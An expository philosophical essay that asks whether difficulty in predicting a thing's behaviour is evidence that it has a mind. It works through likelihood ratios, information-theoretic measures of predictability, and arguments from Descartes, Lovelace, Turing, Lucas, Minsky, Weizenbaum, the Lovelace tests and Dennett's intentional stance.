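# Predictive difficulty as a criterion for attributing mind or personhood

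## What the criterion claims and the terms it needs

Predictive difficulty is a criterion that people use, mostly without stating it, to distinguish things with minds from things without them. People tend to credit something with a mind, or at least a will, when they cannot foresee what it will do, and to call it mechanical when they can foresee its every move. For example, people commonly say that a computer "has a mind of its own" when it freezes for no reason they can find. In 1948, Alan Turing remarked on much the same tendency in judgements of intelligence.

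In *Making Sense by Making Sentient*, Waytz, Morewedge and colleagues (2010) tested whether people attribute more mind to computers that malfunction more often. They asked 49 students how often their computers malfunctioned and how much the machines appeared to have minds of their own, and the two ratings correlated at .52. A second group of 63 students rated whether their computers behaved as if they had beliefs and desires, and this correlated with malfunctioning at .34. The samples are too small to draw much from the difference between the correlations. The researchers also note that computers that often break down may differ in other ways, such as how long their owners have had them or how well their owners understand them. In Chicago Booth's *Are you looking at me*, Nicholas Epley, a psychologist and co-author of the study, says that drivers make no inferences about a car that starts,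 but attribute a mind to one that won't start and get angry at it.

People could make this inference constantly and be wrong every time, so none of this settles whether it is any good. To judge it, we first need to specify which claim is meant, because the criterion can be read as at least three claims of very different strength.

### Three versions of the claim

The sufficiency claim is the boldest: whatever is hard to predict has a mind. One hard-to-predict thing without a mind refutes it, and a fair die looks like such a thing. (A panpsychist, who holds that everything has some experience, would reject the example, but would have no use for the criterion either.)

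The necessity claim is that whatever a simple rule predicts does not deliberate, or has no mind. A simple rule is a short mapping from the present stimulus, or the recent history, to a response, with no mention of goals or beliefs. "When the bell rings, the dog salivates" is a simple rule, but "The dog takes whichever route gets it to food soonest" is not, however well it predicts, because it refers to a goal. One deliberator whom a simple rule predicts would refute the claim. An example is a commuter who compares the train with the bus every morning and always finds the train better. A defender could fairly reply that the rule will fail on the day of a rail strike, but then the claim needs to state the range of circumstances in which the rule has to hold.

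The evidence claim concedes the exceptions. It holds only that hard-to-predict behaviour raises the probability of a mind, so no single die or commuter can refute it. What matters is how often such behaviour turns up with a mind and without one, and the likelihood ratio compares the two:

likelihood ratio = P(hard to predict | mind) ÷ P(hard to predict | no mind)

An observer who finds a thing hard to predict multiplies the prior odds that it has a mind by the likelihood ratio, which is the share of things with minds that are hard to predict divided by the share of things without minds that are. Suppose that in some collection these shares are 60 and 20 per cent, so the ratio is 3. If one thing in ten has a mind, the odds rise from 1 to 9 to 3 to 9, and the probability from 10 to 25 per cent. For a thing that is easy to predict, the ratio is 40 to 80, or one half, which lowers the probability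 from 10 to about 5 per cent. An observer who counts difficulty as evidence for a mind is therefore committed to counting ease as evidence against one.

Refuting the evidence claim means showing that the ratio is 1 or less, and the ratio depends heavily on which mindless things are in the collection. If they are tables and kettles, hardly any are hard to predict, so the ratio is large. Perhaps 90 per cent of roulette wheels, storms and encrypted files are hard to predict, so with these the ratio drops to 60/90 and difficulty becomes evidence against a mind. The owner of the frozen computer should compare it with other computers, which often freeze and which no one, on reflection, suspects of having minds. The sufficiency claim is the limiting case in which no mindless thing is hard to predict, so the denominator is zero.

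*Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026) reports such ratios for a whole battery of indicators of consciousness. The ratio is about 28 for humans and below 1 for large language models, the systems behind chatbots. The paper endorses the comparisons between systems only tentatively and does not endorse the absolute probabilities.

### Measuring predictive difficulty

The criterion still requires a numerical measure of how hard something is to predict. If a predictor gives probability p to the outcome that then occurs, the surprisal of that outcome is log₂(1/p) bits. Surprisal is zero when the predictor was certain of the outcome, and it rises as p falls. Entropy is the average surprisal when the predictor knows the true probabilities. A two-headed coin has an entropy of zero, and a fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit per toss. If a coin lands heads nine times in ten, the surprisal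 is 0.15 bits for heads and 3.32 bits for tails, which gives an entropy of 0.47 bits per toss.

An observer who wrongly takes the nine-in-ten coin for a fair one has one bit of surprise per toss. Learning the coin's true odds removes the 0.53 bits that come from the mistake, on average, but leaves the other 0.47. When a computer startles someone, the surprise is often of the kind that learning can remove. For example, a technician with the error log might have predicted a crash that surprised the user.

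Entropy assumes a predictor with unlimited computing power. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, dropped that assumption and measured uncertainty relative to the predictors that an observer is able to use. Their quantity makes a good working definition of predictive difficulty:

difficulty of Y, given information X and predictor class V = the smallest value, over all predictors f in V, of the average of log₂ 1/f(Y | X)

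Y is the behaviour, X is the information available to the predictor beforehand, and V is the set of all predictors that fit the stated computing budget. The term f(Y | X) is the probability that predictor f assigned to the behaviour that occurred. Difficulty is the average error of the best predictor in V over a series of occasions, so a single startling act has a surprisal but no difficulty in this sense.

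If V contains every possible predictor, the quantity is Shannon's entropy. Adding predictors to V can lower the difficulty but never raise it. Extra information never raises it either, since a predictor may ignore that information. Xu and colleagues give the example of encrypted messages intercepted from an opponent, which would reveal the opponent's plans to someone with infinite computation but practically nothing to anyone without it.

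Difficulty therefore belongs to a pair, a system and a predictor, and "its behaviour is unpredictable" is an unfinished sentence until someone names the predictor. The choice of class matters a good deal for the criterion. If V holds only simple rules, a driver who detours around every closed road is hard to predict. If V also holds models with goals in them, "she is going to the airport" predicts most of her turns. (The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this way of predicting the intentional stance.)

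Pseudo-random number generators show that the same system can be much harder for one observer to predict than for another. Each is a short deterministic program that stretches a starting number, the seed, into a long stream that looks random. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) compared observers of a cryptographically secure generator that turns a seed of k bits into a stream of n bits. For an observer without computing limits, the stream has k bits of entropy. They proved that it has almost n bits for an observer limited to polynomial time, meaning computations whose number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. A million-bit stream from a 128-bit seed therefore leaves the first observer with 128 bits of uncertainty and the second with about a million. Secure generators are only conjectured to exist, though modern cryptography relies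 on that conjecture.

Weaker generators become easier to predict once a network has trained on them. *(How) Can Transformers Predict Pseudo-Random Numbers?* (2025) found that transformers, the type of neural network behind language models, can learn to continue the output of simple linear generators. *Learning Pseudorandom Numbers with Transformers* (Tao and Barkeshli, 2025) tested a harder family, which includes the default generator of NumPy, a widely used numerical library. On small versions with a 16-bit internal state, trained networks predicted the next output almost perfectly after 128 outputs. The number of outputs they needed for 90 per cent accuracy grew as half the square root of the generator's modulus, the number of internal states it cycles through. NumPy's own version has a 128-bit state, far larger than those tested. If the same relationship held at that size, a network would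 need about 9 × 10¹⁸ outputs to reach the same accuracy.

Once error has a unit, the evidence claim turns into a calculation. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, moved a triangle around a small grid world containing four coloured balloons and scored its path under two sorts of model. "Device" models map the cell in front of the triangle and its last move to its next move, which makes them simple rules in the sense used above. "Agent" models assume that the triangle is heading, more or less efficiently, for one of the balloons. The logarithm of the likelihood ratio is then the difference between the two errors, here in natural-log units:

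| Path | Error of device models | Error of agent models | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running in circles, 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | device |
| Straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | agent, by roughly 900 to 1 |
| Random moves, 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | device, by about 12 to 1 |

Guessing the four directions evenly would have given a loss of 138.6 on the random path, so neither sort of model predicted it better than chance. That path was the hardest to predict, but it did not look like an agent's. The odds change with the difference between the two sorts of models' errors, which was small because both did badly. Orseau and colleagues use "agent" to mean a system best described by a goal, without implying experience, and they stress that the verdict depends on the observer's background knowledge.

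### Five sources of difficulty

Two systems can be equally hard to predict for quite different reasons, and only some of the reasons have anything to do with minds.

*Missing information* is an existing fact that the predictor doesn't know, such as which card is lying face down on a table. Telling the predictor that fact removes the difficulty.

*Noise* is variation that carries no information about the system's goals or situation. A given predictor has no way to remove it, although the same variation may be missing information for another observer.

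*Chaos* is the rapid growth of small errors. If errors in a forecast grow tenfold every second, measuring the starting state a thousand times more precisely extends the forecast by three seconds. Finzi and colleagues note that an observer who cannot forecast the exact state of a chaotic system can still learn how often it visits each region in the long run.

In cases of *long computation*, the predictor knows everything relevant but cannot work out the consequences in time. Chess engines are the standard case. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained networks on some 15 billion move evaluations by the engine Stockfish 16 to see how well the networks could reproduce its judgements without searching through future moves. The largest network played at grandmaster level in fast games against humans and solved 95.4 per cent of a set of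 chess puzzles, compared with 99.8 per cent for Stockfish. Ruoss and colleagues concluded that perfect imitation was still out of reach. A predictor with a copy of the engine and the same computing time would reproduce its judgements with almost no error.

*Dependence on unknown goals* is a kind of missing information, but it deserves its own name because the missing fact is about a mind or something like one. For example, a stranger's path through a supermarket looks erratic until one sees the shopping list.

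| System | Main source of difficulty | What would lower it |
|---|---|---|
| Die | Noise, for any ordinary observer | An exact measurement of the throw |
| Double pendulum | Chaos | Finer measurement, for a short while |
| Pseudo-random number generator | Missing information (the seed), which takes long computation to recover | The seed, or enough outputs and computing power |
| Chess engine | Long computation | Running a copy of the engine |
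| Person | Unknown goals, mixed with all the others | Learning what the person wants and believes |

If dice, pendulums and number generators have no minds, the sufficiency claim is false. The evidence claim could still be true, but the table suggests that difficulty is evidence of a mind only to the extent that the observer can rule out the sources of difficulty that mindless things also have. The observer cannot tell from the size of the error alone which source produced it.

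### Deliberation, mind, consciousness and personhood

The word "mind" in the criterion covers several things, and it is possible to have one without the others. Deliberation means choosing between possible actions by representing them and comparing their expected outcomes. Having a mind, in the broad sense, means having states such as beliefs, goals or experiences. Consciousness is narrower and means having experiences at all. Personhood is the standing of someone who can be held responsible, or who has the full range of moral or legal claims on others.

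A chess engine that searches through moves and compares their values meets the definition of deliberation, but few people conclude that it feels anything. A newborn presumably feels a great deal and deliberates very little. A company can sign contracts and answer for them in court without having any experiences. Philosophers' definitions of a person also require more than a mind. Waytz and colleagues quote two, neither of which mentions predictability. Boethius defined a person as "an individual substance of a rational nature", and John Locke as a thinking being that can consider itself the same at different times and places.

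According to Waytz and Young (2014), in *Two motivations for two dimensions of mind*, people who credit a thing with agency (planning and acting) also tend to credit it with experience, so the two ratings correlate highly. They hypothesised that wanting to predict and control a thing draws attention to its agency, while wanting company draws attention to its feelings. If they are right, an owner who says a computer has "a mind of its own" is mostly reacting to its apparent agency, and the suggestion that it has feelings is incidental.

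Each of these properties needs its own likelihood ratio. Behaviour that is ten times more likely from a deliberator than from a simple mechanism might be no more likely from a conscious system than from an unconscious one. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues, 2026) treats consciousness and intelligence as independent in principle, and moral patienthood, the status of a being whose suffering or interests count, as a further question. In the paper's model, evidence about fine-grained organisation carries more weight for consciousness than evidence from outward behaviour. Its illustrative probabilities for current language models run from below 0.01 to roughly 0.8, depending on which theories of consciousness one favours and how one reads the evidence. Predictive difficulty is a fact about outward behaviour, so even a strong result about it would leave most of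 that range open.

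## Arguments that surprising behaviour shows a mind

René Descartes gave an early form of the argument in his *Discourse on Method* (1637), where he suggested two tests for telling a human being from a machine made to look like one. The first was conversation. Descartes could imagine a machine that uttered words, and even one that cried out when touched in a certain place, but not one that could sensibly answer whatever anyone said to it, as even the dullest people can. The second was to try the machine at many different tasks. It might do some of them better than people, as a clock keeps better time, but it would fail at others and so reveal that it acted from the arrangement of its parts and not from understanding.

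Both tests rest on Descartes's view of machines. He held that reason is a universal instrument, useful in any situation, whereas a machine needs a particular arrangement of parts for each action. He thought no machine could in practice contain enough arrangements to cope with everything that happens in a life, so something that keeps acting sensibly must have reason. The behaviour has to be sensible as well as surprising. A machine that shouted random words would be harder to predict than any person, but it would fail the conversation test at once.

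The premise is weaker than it looks, because the number of possible arrangements grows much faster than the number of parts. Ten switches with two positions each have 1,024 settings. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) put the number of possible states of the computer then working at Manchester at about 10⁵⁰'⁰⁰⁰. He also explained that one digital computer, with enough storage and speed, can imitate any other machine that moves between a finite number of distinct states, using a new programme for each but no new parts. Fixed machinery can therefore respond differently to far more situations than anyone will ever put it in. Counting parts doesn't establish whether those responses would be sensible.

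### Lovelace's objection

Ada Lovelace published notes in 1843 on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never completed. She wrote that the Engine "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do only what people knew how to order it to do.

A century later, the first electronic computers revived the complaint. Proudfoot (2020), in *Rethinking Turing's Test and the Philosophical Implications*, describes the public dispute in Britain over "electronic brains", at a time when many philosophers took free will to mean the power to originate one's own actions. Douglas Hartree, a computing pioneer, wrote that the machines could do only what their operators instructed. The neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson said in 1949 that a machine solves only the problems people give it, by a method its operator has arranged beforehand. He thought that reflexes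 and determinism explained much of human behaviour too, but left "a fringe" in which free will might act. He also thought this fringe grew with the complexity of the nervous system.

Jefferson looked for the will in whatever the known causes failed to explain, which is close to looking for it wherever prediction fails. Lovelace's remark is about ordering a machine to do something, which is different from foreseeing what it will do. A person can order a computer to find the millionth digit of pi without knowing what the digit is. Her remark therefore leaves open how much a machine that obeys orders might surprise the person who gave them.

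### Turing on surprise

Alan Turing wrote about surprise several times, and more cautiously than his best-known lines suggest. He first discussed it in *Intelligent Machinery*, a 1948 report for the National Physical Laboratory, which Proudfoot quotes at length in *A New Interpretation of the Turing Test*. Turing called intelligence an "emotional concept" because whether we regard something as intelligent depends as much on our own state of mind and training as on the thing itself. He wrote that we have "little temptation to imagine intelligence" if we can explain and predict a thing's behaviour, or if there seems to be little plan behind it. One person might therefore find an object intelligent while another, who had worked out its rules, did not.

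Turing's remark about plans excludes dice, because a die is unpredictable but nobody sees a plan in it. So even in 1948, he was not claiming that unpredictability is enough to show intelligence.

Turing followed the passage with a small experiment. A person called C, a rather poor chess player, plays against an opponent in another room. The opponent is either A, another poor player, or a "paper machine", a set of written rules that an operator, B, works through by hand. C may find it hard to tell which opponent is making the moves, and Turing reported having done a version of the experiment himself. Given some time, B can easily work out every move the rules will produce, although C finds the same moves hard to predict.

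In the 1950 paper, Turing took up Lovelace's objection in the form that a machine can never "take us by surprise". He replied that "machines take me by surprise with great frequency", but conceded that this was mostly because he hadn't calculated what to expect, or had done so in a "hurried, slipshod fashion". He didn't expect this reply to persuade a critic, who would say that such surprises reflect no credit on the machine. He added only that appreciating a surprise takes as much of a "creative mental act" whether the surprise comes from a machine, a person or a book.

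Turing's reply refutes the claim that machines never surprise anyone. He traced that claim to the mistaken assumption that a mind presented with a fact sees all its consequences at once. But his reply gives no reason to credit the machine with a mind, since a surprise that more careful arithmetic would have prevented is mainly evidence that the person was careless.

Elsewhere in the paper, Turing used an unpredictable machine to attack an argument that people are not machines. The argument is roughly that people would be no better than machines if they lived by a definite set of rules, but there is no such set, so people are not machines. Turing agreed that nobody can write rules of conduct for every circumstance. For example, a driver who stops at red and goes at green still needs to know what to do when a faulty light shows both. But the conclusion doesn't follow, because a machine might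 also lack rules of that kind. The argument becomes valid if "rules" means laws of nature that govern the body, but then nobody can establish that there are none, because nobody can say they have searched long enough.

To show how little a failed search proves, Turing described a programme he had set up on the Manchester computer. It used 1,000 units of storage and replied to a sixteen-figure number with another within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from the replies to predict the answer to an untried number. The programme is short and entirely rule-governed, and Turing didn't suggest that it had a mind, so it is a direct counterexample to the sufficiency claim, which people often quote him to support.

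Some people said that a computer with a random element, such as an electronic die, had free will, but Turing wrote that he would not use the phrase himself. He pointed out that an observer cannot normally tell whether a machine has a random element, because a machine that bases its choices on the digits of pi looks much the same. He suggested that intelligent behaviour departs only slightly from the "completely disciplined behaviour" of ordinary computation, without becoming random or falling into pointless loops.

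Turing's more positive claim about surprise concerns machines that learn. He expected the teacher of such a machine to know little about what went on inside it, but still to be able to predict its behaviour to some extent. In a 1951 talk quoted by Proudfoot, he said that we should be pleased when a learning machine surprises us, as we are when a pupil does something that nobody explicitly taught. If a programme led to a machine "doing something interesting which we had not anticipated", he was inclined to say that the machine had originated it.

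Someone with the full programme, a record of the training and enough time could presumably have predicted this too, which raises the question of how it differs from the surprises that Turing attributed in 1950 to his own slipshod calculations. The comparison with the pupil suggests an answer. A teacher who had known more about a child might have foreseen the child's clever proof, but the proof would still be the child's, because the teacher neither supplied it nor knew of it. On this view, origination depends on who or what did the work, and the teacher's surprise is only a sign that the teacher did not do it.

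### Proudfoot's reading

Proudfoot gives surprise a larger part than that. She argues that intelligence and free will were, for Turing, response-dependent concepts. Red is the usual example of such a concept: on a response-dependence theory, a thing is red if it looks red to normal people in normal conditions. She reconstructs Turing's view of intelligence from his imitation game, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a hidden human and a hidden computer and tries to tell which is which:

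- A computer thinks if, in the actual world, it appears intelligent to an average interrogator in an imitation game with no limits on the topic.
- A computer is the ultimate origin of its actions, and so has free will, if, in the actual world, it appears so to average educators who are teaching it to generalise from experience.

Each condition is meant to be sufficient, so a machine could fail it and still think or act freely. "Average" excludes experts in AI from judging the game. The educators are competent teachers, but they may have no detailed knowledge of how the machine works. "In the actual world" is meant to exclude a machine that finds every reply in a lookup table, since a table long enough for open conversation could not exist.

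If Proudfoot is right, the response of the right kind of judge is part of what it is to be intelligent or free, so it is a mistake to ask how strongly surprise supports a hypothesis about the machine's insides. She contrasts this with the philosopher James Moor's reading, on which success in the game is good inductive evidence of thinking. Her objection to Moor is that Turing accepted, in a 1952 broadcast, that the judge may not go behind the scenes to criticise the machine's method. Turing also said in the broadcast that as soon as we can see cause and effect working themselves out in a brain, we regard what is going on as "a sort of unimaginative donkey-work" and no longer as thinking.

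Turing's phrases "temptation to imagine intelligence" and "one regards it as" describe how people judge, so he could have thought that people judge this way without thinking that they are right to do so.

The analogy with colour is also strained. The normal conditions for seeing red are ones in which people see well, such as daylight. Proudfoot's educators qualify partly because they don't know what is inside the machine, so learning more about it disqualifies them. A defender could answer that we credit each other with free will in the same ignorance, as hardly anyone knows what a friend's neurons are doing. That is true, but this view also implies that average judges who are easily fooled are not mistaken. If a crude programme convinced most of them in an unrestricted game, it would count as thinking, and an engineer's objection that it was only matching keywords would be irrelevant.

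### Lucas on machines with minds of their own

The philosopher John Lucas went further than Turing in one respect, because he treated unpredictability as a mark of a mind that no machine could have. Most of Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, is an argument from Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem that no machine is an adequate model of a mind. Near the end he turns to an analogy of Turing's. A pile of uranium below a critical size damps down any disturbance, while above that size the disturbance grows. Turing had wondered whether a machine could be "supercritical" too, so that an idea fed into it would set off many more. Lucas's answer has four steps:

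1. We can understand the whole of a machine from the operation of its parts. Each part either does what its construction and initial state determine or chooses at random among a fixed number of definite operations.
2. Above some level of complexity, an artefact might cease to be predictable, even in principle, and do intelligent things that nobody had programmed into it.
3. Such an artefact would have a mind of its own.
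4. By step 1, it would no longer be a machine, even if people had built it from valves and relays.

Lucas said that the makers of such an unpredictable artefact would have created a mind in much the sense that parents do. He acknowledged that by this stage the thesis was becoming "more a matter of conceptual analysis than mathematical discovery". Step 4 is a matter of definition, so a critic could accept that such an artefact is possible and still call it a machine, disagreeing with Lucas only about what to call it.

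Step 2 contains the substantial claim, but complexity probably could never have the effect Lucas describes. He says earlier in the paper that anyone with enough time could calculate a determined machine's output from its construction and inputs. Adding parts only makes that calculation longer. Undecidability limits what anyone can prove about a programme's eventual behaviour, but it doesn't prevent anyone from following the programme step by step. Adding a random device doesn't help either, because step 1 allows machines to have those. A computer that regularly surprised its makers would therefore still be a machine by Lucas's definition, and would not have met his condition for a mind.

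Lucas's condition excludes dice, pseudo-random generators and chess engines, which a test of surprise alone cannot do. But no observer could tell when a system met it, because a failure to predict the system could also be due to long computation or hidden randomness. Turing's point that we can never say we have searched enough applies here too.

Lucas also requires that the unpredictable behaviour be something "which we recognized as intelligent, and not just mistakes or random shots". Descartes had asked for appropriate answers and Turing for interesting results, so none of the three relies on unpredictability alone. This requirement of quality raises the question of how much surprise itself adds to the case for a mind.

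A chess move can be surprising without showing skill. A beginner's blunder and a master's sacrifice may surprise a spectator equally, but only the sacrifice wins the game and makes the spectator think well of the player. If just one of 30 legal moves wins, a player who moves at random has a 1 in 30 chance of finding it, and a 1 in 27,000 chance of finding the winning move in three such positions in a row. Repeated success is therefore strong evidence against luck, even if the spectator foresaw every move.

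Surprise can still be evidence that a machine did not take its answer from a stored list. Suppose a programmer knows which winning moves were typed in beforehand and is surprised by the move the machine makes. The move probably did not come from the list, and some process in the machine probably found it. This inference works only if the surprised person would have known about a stored answer, and it provides little evidence about whether the process was deliberation or something simpler.

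### Surprise as a fact about the observer

Others see the same link between surprise and mind as a reason to distrust judgements about minds. Minsky (1965), in *Matter, Mind and Models*, observed that a person who thoroughly understands a machine has no urge to attribute "volition" to it. Someone who understands it less well has only an incomplete model and fills the gaps with ideas such as volition.

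Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, argued that people use the idea of a will to explain their own behaviour. When they ask how their minds work, they recognise rules in some areas but not in others. They could attribute the rest to chance, but they find being at the mercy of chance as humiliating as being at the mercy of rules. So they add a third part, the will. They can say nothing definite about it, because whenever they notice a regularity in it, they move that regularity to the area with rules. Minsky conjectured that people learn to resent compulsion in childhood and later resent being told that laws control their behaviour. He offered no experiments in support and described his paper as unfinished. If he is right, people associate the will with unpredictability because they exclude from it everything they can predict.

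Joseph Weizenbaum (1966) made a similar observation about programmes in his paper on ELIZA, an early chatbot. ELIZA searched a typed sentence for keywords, broke the sentence up according to a stored pattern and reassembled the pieces into a reply. In the script that imitated a psychotherapist, a mention of someone's mother could prompt a request to hear more about the family. Weizenbaum wrote that such programmes can dazzle even experienced observers, but lose their magic once someone explains plainly how they work. The observer sees a collection of procedures, thinks anyone could have written them and stops calling the programme intelligent. Weizenbaum said he was explaining ELIZA to bring about this change of mind.

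*Agency is bugs and uncertainty*, a 2015 post on the forum LessWrong, generalises the idea. It tentatively suggests that agency, the capacity to act and make choices, is often just how behaviour looks to an observer who cannot explain or predict it. Users get angry at misbehaving software as if it were an enemy, while the programmer who wrote it sees a bug. A computer-controlled game character seems less like an agent the better a player can predict it. People would seem like automatons to a being that could predict them almost perfectly.

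One commenter objected that most people don't see any agency in coin flips and dice rolls. The post anticipates this by distinguishing randomness from the kind of uncertainty that makes something look like an agent, which is the inability to make any useful prediction about it. Knowing that a coin lands heads half the time is already a useful prediction.

That reply works for fair coins but not for loaded ones. A gambler who keeps losing bets on a loaded coin usually suspects its maker of cheating rather than the coin of having a will. The same commenter suggested that the appearance of agency requires a mixture of pattern and unpredictability, where predictions do better than chance but occasionally fail badly.

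The author gave the example of a tornado. Someone who kept trying to escape it and kept misjudging its path would feel that it had "a mind of its own". A commenter answered that tornadoes don't follow people by chance, so one that did follow someone would be evidence of a purpose. The author replied that the victim's movements might be disturbing the air and steering the tornado, but the commenter thought this too improbable to count for much. Both overlooked how predictable such a tornado would be. Anyone who noticed it following the victim could forecast its path from the victim's, and the forecast would be good because it treated the tornado as having a target.

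Another exchange in *Agency is bugs and uncertainty* concerns a video-game player whom a stronger opponent accused of playing "like a robot" because he reacted the same way every time. A commenter replied that the player's problem was being predictably wrong, and that the opponent would probably have admired his judgement if his moves had been predictably right. The same commenter had written a simulated robot that hunts for food particles, and was willing to grant it a limited sort of agency despite knowing exactly how it worked. This is only one person's report, but it is a counterexample to Minsky's observation if that observation is meant to hold for everyone.

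### What an explanation removes

The debunking writers are probably right that explanations often weaken the urge to see a mind. It is harder to believe that an explanation also removes the mind, because two people can know different amounts about the same machine at the same time. In Turing's chess experiment, C might credit the paper machine with intelligence while B, who holds the rules, does not. If B's knowledge removed the intelligence, the machine would both have it and lack it. The LessWrong post accepts something like this, and says there is no absolute difference between true and apparent agency. Proudfoot avoids the contradiction by specifying whose response counts. Anyone who thinks that having a mind is a fact about the thing itself has to say that B's knowledge changes B's judgement but not whether the machine has a mind.

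Turing compared the search for the real mind to peeling an onion. When we can explain a function of the mind mechanically, we say that it isn't the real mind and strip it away. We do the same to what is underneath, and may eventually reach a skin with nothing inside it. In that case, Turing said, the whole mind is mechanical. Anyone who thinks that something stops having a mind once we can explain it must draw the stranger conclusion that nobody would have a mind if science fully explained the brain.

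It seems better to look at the content of each explanation. ELIZA uses keywords and stored patterns, and nothing in it represents possible actions or compares their results, so an account of how it works is good evidence that it does not deliberate. A full account of a chess engine that searches shows that it does represent possible moves and compare their results. Both accounts make the programme predictable and may make it seem less magical, but the second establishes that the programme deliberates. Similarly, if a neuroscientist predicted a diner's choice of restaurant from a brain model in which the diner weighed the price against the distance, the prediction would confirm that the diner had deliberated.

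This reasoning is less conclusive about consciousness, because theories of consciousness differ on which mechanisms produce experience. Two people could therefore accept the same complete explanation of a system and still disagree about whether it feels anything.

### The Lovelace Test

Selmer Bringsjord, Paul Bello and David Ferrucci (2001) turned Lovelace's objection into a test in *Creativity, the Turing Test, and the (Better) Lovelace Test*. They thought a machine could pass Turing's test by trickery, and they wanted a test that only a machine that originated something could pass. To pass, an artificial agent must produce an output through a process it can repeat, not through a fluke such as a hardware error. The agent's designer, or someone with the same knowledge and resources, must also be unable to explain how the agent produced the output by appeal to its architecture, stored knowledge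 and core functions.

The test deals with some of the weaknesses in Turing's reply of 1950. Requiring a repeatable process excludes malfunctions, such as a computer freezing because of a failing chip. Making the designer the judge excludes programmes like ELIZA, which surprise only people who don't know how they work. Someone with the same knowledge can stand in for the designer, so a machine can't pass just because its designer is careless and easy to surprise.

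Which machines pass the test depends on what counts as an explanation. If a step-by-step record of the computation counts, the designer of a digital computer can always produce one in principle, and no computer will ever pass. If an explanation has to be something that a person can grasp, the test becomes much too easy. Someone could build a neural network with millions of weights, set them at random and leave it untrained. Its outputs would be gibberish, but it would meet both requirements, because the outputs would be repeatable and its designer could say nothing illuminating about why two inputs gave different outputs.

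If neuroscientists explained how a poet's brain had produced a poem and then built an artificial copy of that brain, the copy would fail the test with the same poem because they could explain how it was produced. Yet the copy would have originated as much or as little as the poet did. The test measures the limits of the designers' understanding, which can change while a machine's originality stays the same.

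Mark Riedl dropped the requirement of an inexplicable output in *The Lovelace 2.0 Test of Artificial Creativity and Intelligence* (2014). In this test, a human evaluator asks for an artefact, such as a story or a picture, and sets constraints on it in ordinary language. One of his examples is a story in which a boy falls in love with a girl, aliens abduct the boy, and the girl saves the world with the help of a talking cat. The agent passes if the evaluator is satisfied that the result is a genuine story and meets the constraints, and if a referee agrees that the request was not unrealistic for an average person. Evaluators can then make harder requests, so the test can rank systems as well as pass or fail them.

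Random networks fail Riedl's test, and a system can pass even if its designer understands it perfectly. But surprise plays almost no part in the test. The evaluator describes much of the story before the agent writes it, and a machine that told the most predictable story compatible with the request could still pass. The test is close to Descartes' conversation test, since it requires appropriate responses to requests that nobody could have prepared for one by one. It doesn't exclude a system that has no experiences, or one that doesn't choose its story by comparing alternatives, so a pass proves neither experience nor deliberation.

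## Arguments that minds make behaviour easier to predict

Daniel Dennett, the philosopher who named the intentional stance, held that the sign that something has beliefs and desires is that we can predict it well by assuming it does, typically where simpler methods are of little use. This is nearly the opposite of treating predictive difficulty as a sign of mind, since a die that no method can predict would show no sign of having one.

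### Dennett's three stances

Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, introduced the idea with a computer that plays chess. Its opponent can try to predict the next move in three ways, which Dennett called stances:

1. The *physical stance* starts from the machine's physical state and applies the laws of nature. This would work in principle, but there are far too many variables for anyone to do it. People mostly use this stance for breakdowns, as when they predict that a computer won't respond because nobody has plugged it in.
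2. The *design stance* ignores what the machine is made of and assumes that it will do what its design requires. Someone who had the programme could follow its instructions to the next move.
3. The *intentional stance* also assumes that the design is a good one. The opponent asks which move would be the most rational, given the machine's goals, the rules of chess and the information the machine has.

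Each stance requires less detail than the one before but adds an assumption. A prediction from the design stance can fail because a part is broken, and one from the intentional stance can also fail because the programme plays badly, even when every part works. Dennett thought the risk worth taking because the best chess computers had already become too complex for even their designers to predict from the design stance.

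*True Believers* (Dennett 1981) sets out the intentional strategy as a procedure. We treat the thing as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want given its place in the world, and predict that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants. By default, we assume that it believes the truths that matter to its interests and that its experience has made available to it, and that it has basic desires, such as those for food and survival. Dennett (1971) gave the example of a mouse that can see a cat waiting at one mousehole and cheese at another. We can predict which way the mouse will go without knowing anything about its brain or training.

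These predictions are often coarse. Dennett estimated that perhaps only half a dozen of the legal moves in a typical chess position are worth considering. If there are 30 legal moves, an observer who treats them all as equally likely has an error of 4.9 bits, and one who narrows them to six equally likely moves has an error of 2.6 bits. An observer using the strategy may be able to predict which side a politician will take, but not the politician's exact words.

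In 1971, Dennett claimed only that treating the computer as if it had beliefs works for predicting its behaviour, and he thought worrying about whether it really had them was misplaced. By 1981, he held that any system whose behaviour is "reliably and voluminously predictable" by the intentional strategy is a believer in the fullest sense, and that there is nothing more to being one. This thesis concerns beliefs and desires. It doesn't imply that every believer has experiences, and Dennett set further conditions for personhood.

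### The lectern and the Martian

The thesis seems to count far too many things as having minds. Dennett imagined that the lectern in his lecture room believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there. If it were rational, it would stay put, and it does. Dennett answered that attributing these beliefs and desires adds no predictive power, because we already knew what the lectern would do and chose its beliefs to fit. The rule "it stays where it is" already predicts this without error, so a model with goals cannot improve on it.

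The philosopher Robert Nozick suggested a more serious objection. Suppose Martians knew enough physics to predict everything we do from the motions of particles. They could predict the stock market's closing figures days in advance without treating anyone as having beliefs or desires, just as engineers can predict what a thermostat will do without treating it as having them. If we are believers only because attributing beliefs to us helps to predict our behaviour, it seems that we would not be believers from the Martians' point of view.

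Dennett replied that the Martians would be missing something real. Suppose they predict the exact movements of a stockbroker's fingers and vocal cords as he orders 500 shares of General Motors. The broker could have placed the same order with countless other movements, or someone else could have placed it, and the market would have carried on in the same way. Martians who don't see this have missed a pattern that holds across all those cases.

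He then imagined a contest between a Martian and a human. Both listen as a Mrs Gardner answers the telephone and learns that the caller is coming home within the hour, is bringing the boss to dinner and will pick up some wine. The human predicts that a car will arrive within the hour and that two people will get out, one of them with a bottle. The Martian predicts the same, but only after calculating a vast number of physical interactions, including the braking that prevents a collision five miles away. The human's success would look like magic to someone without the ideas of belief and desire.

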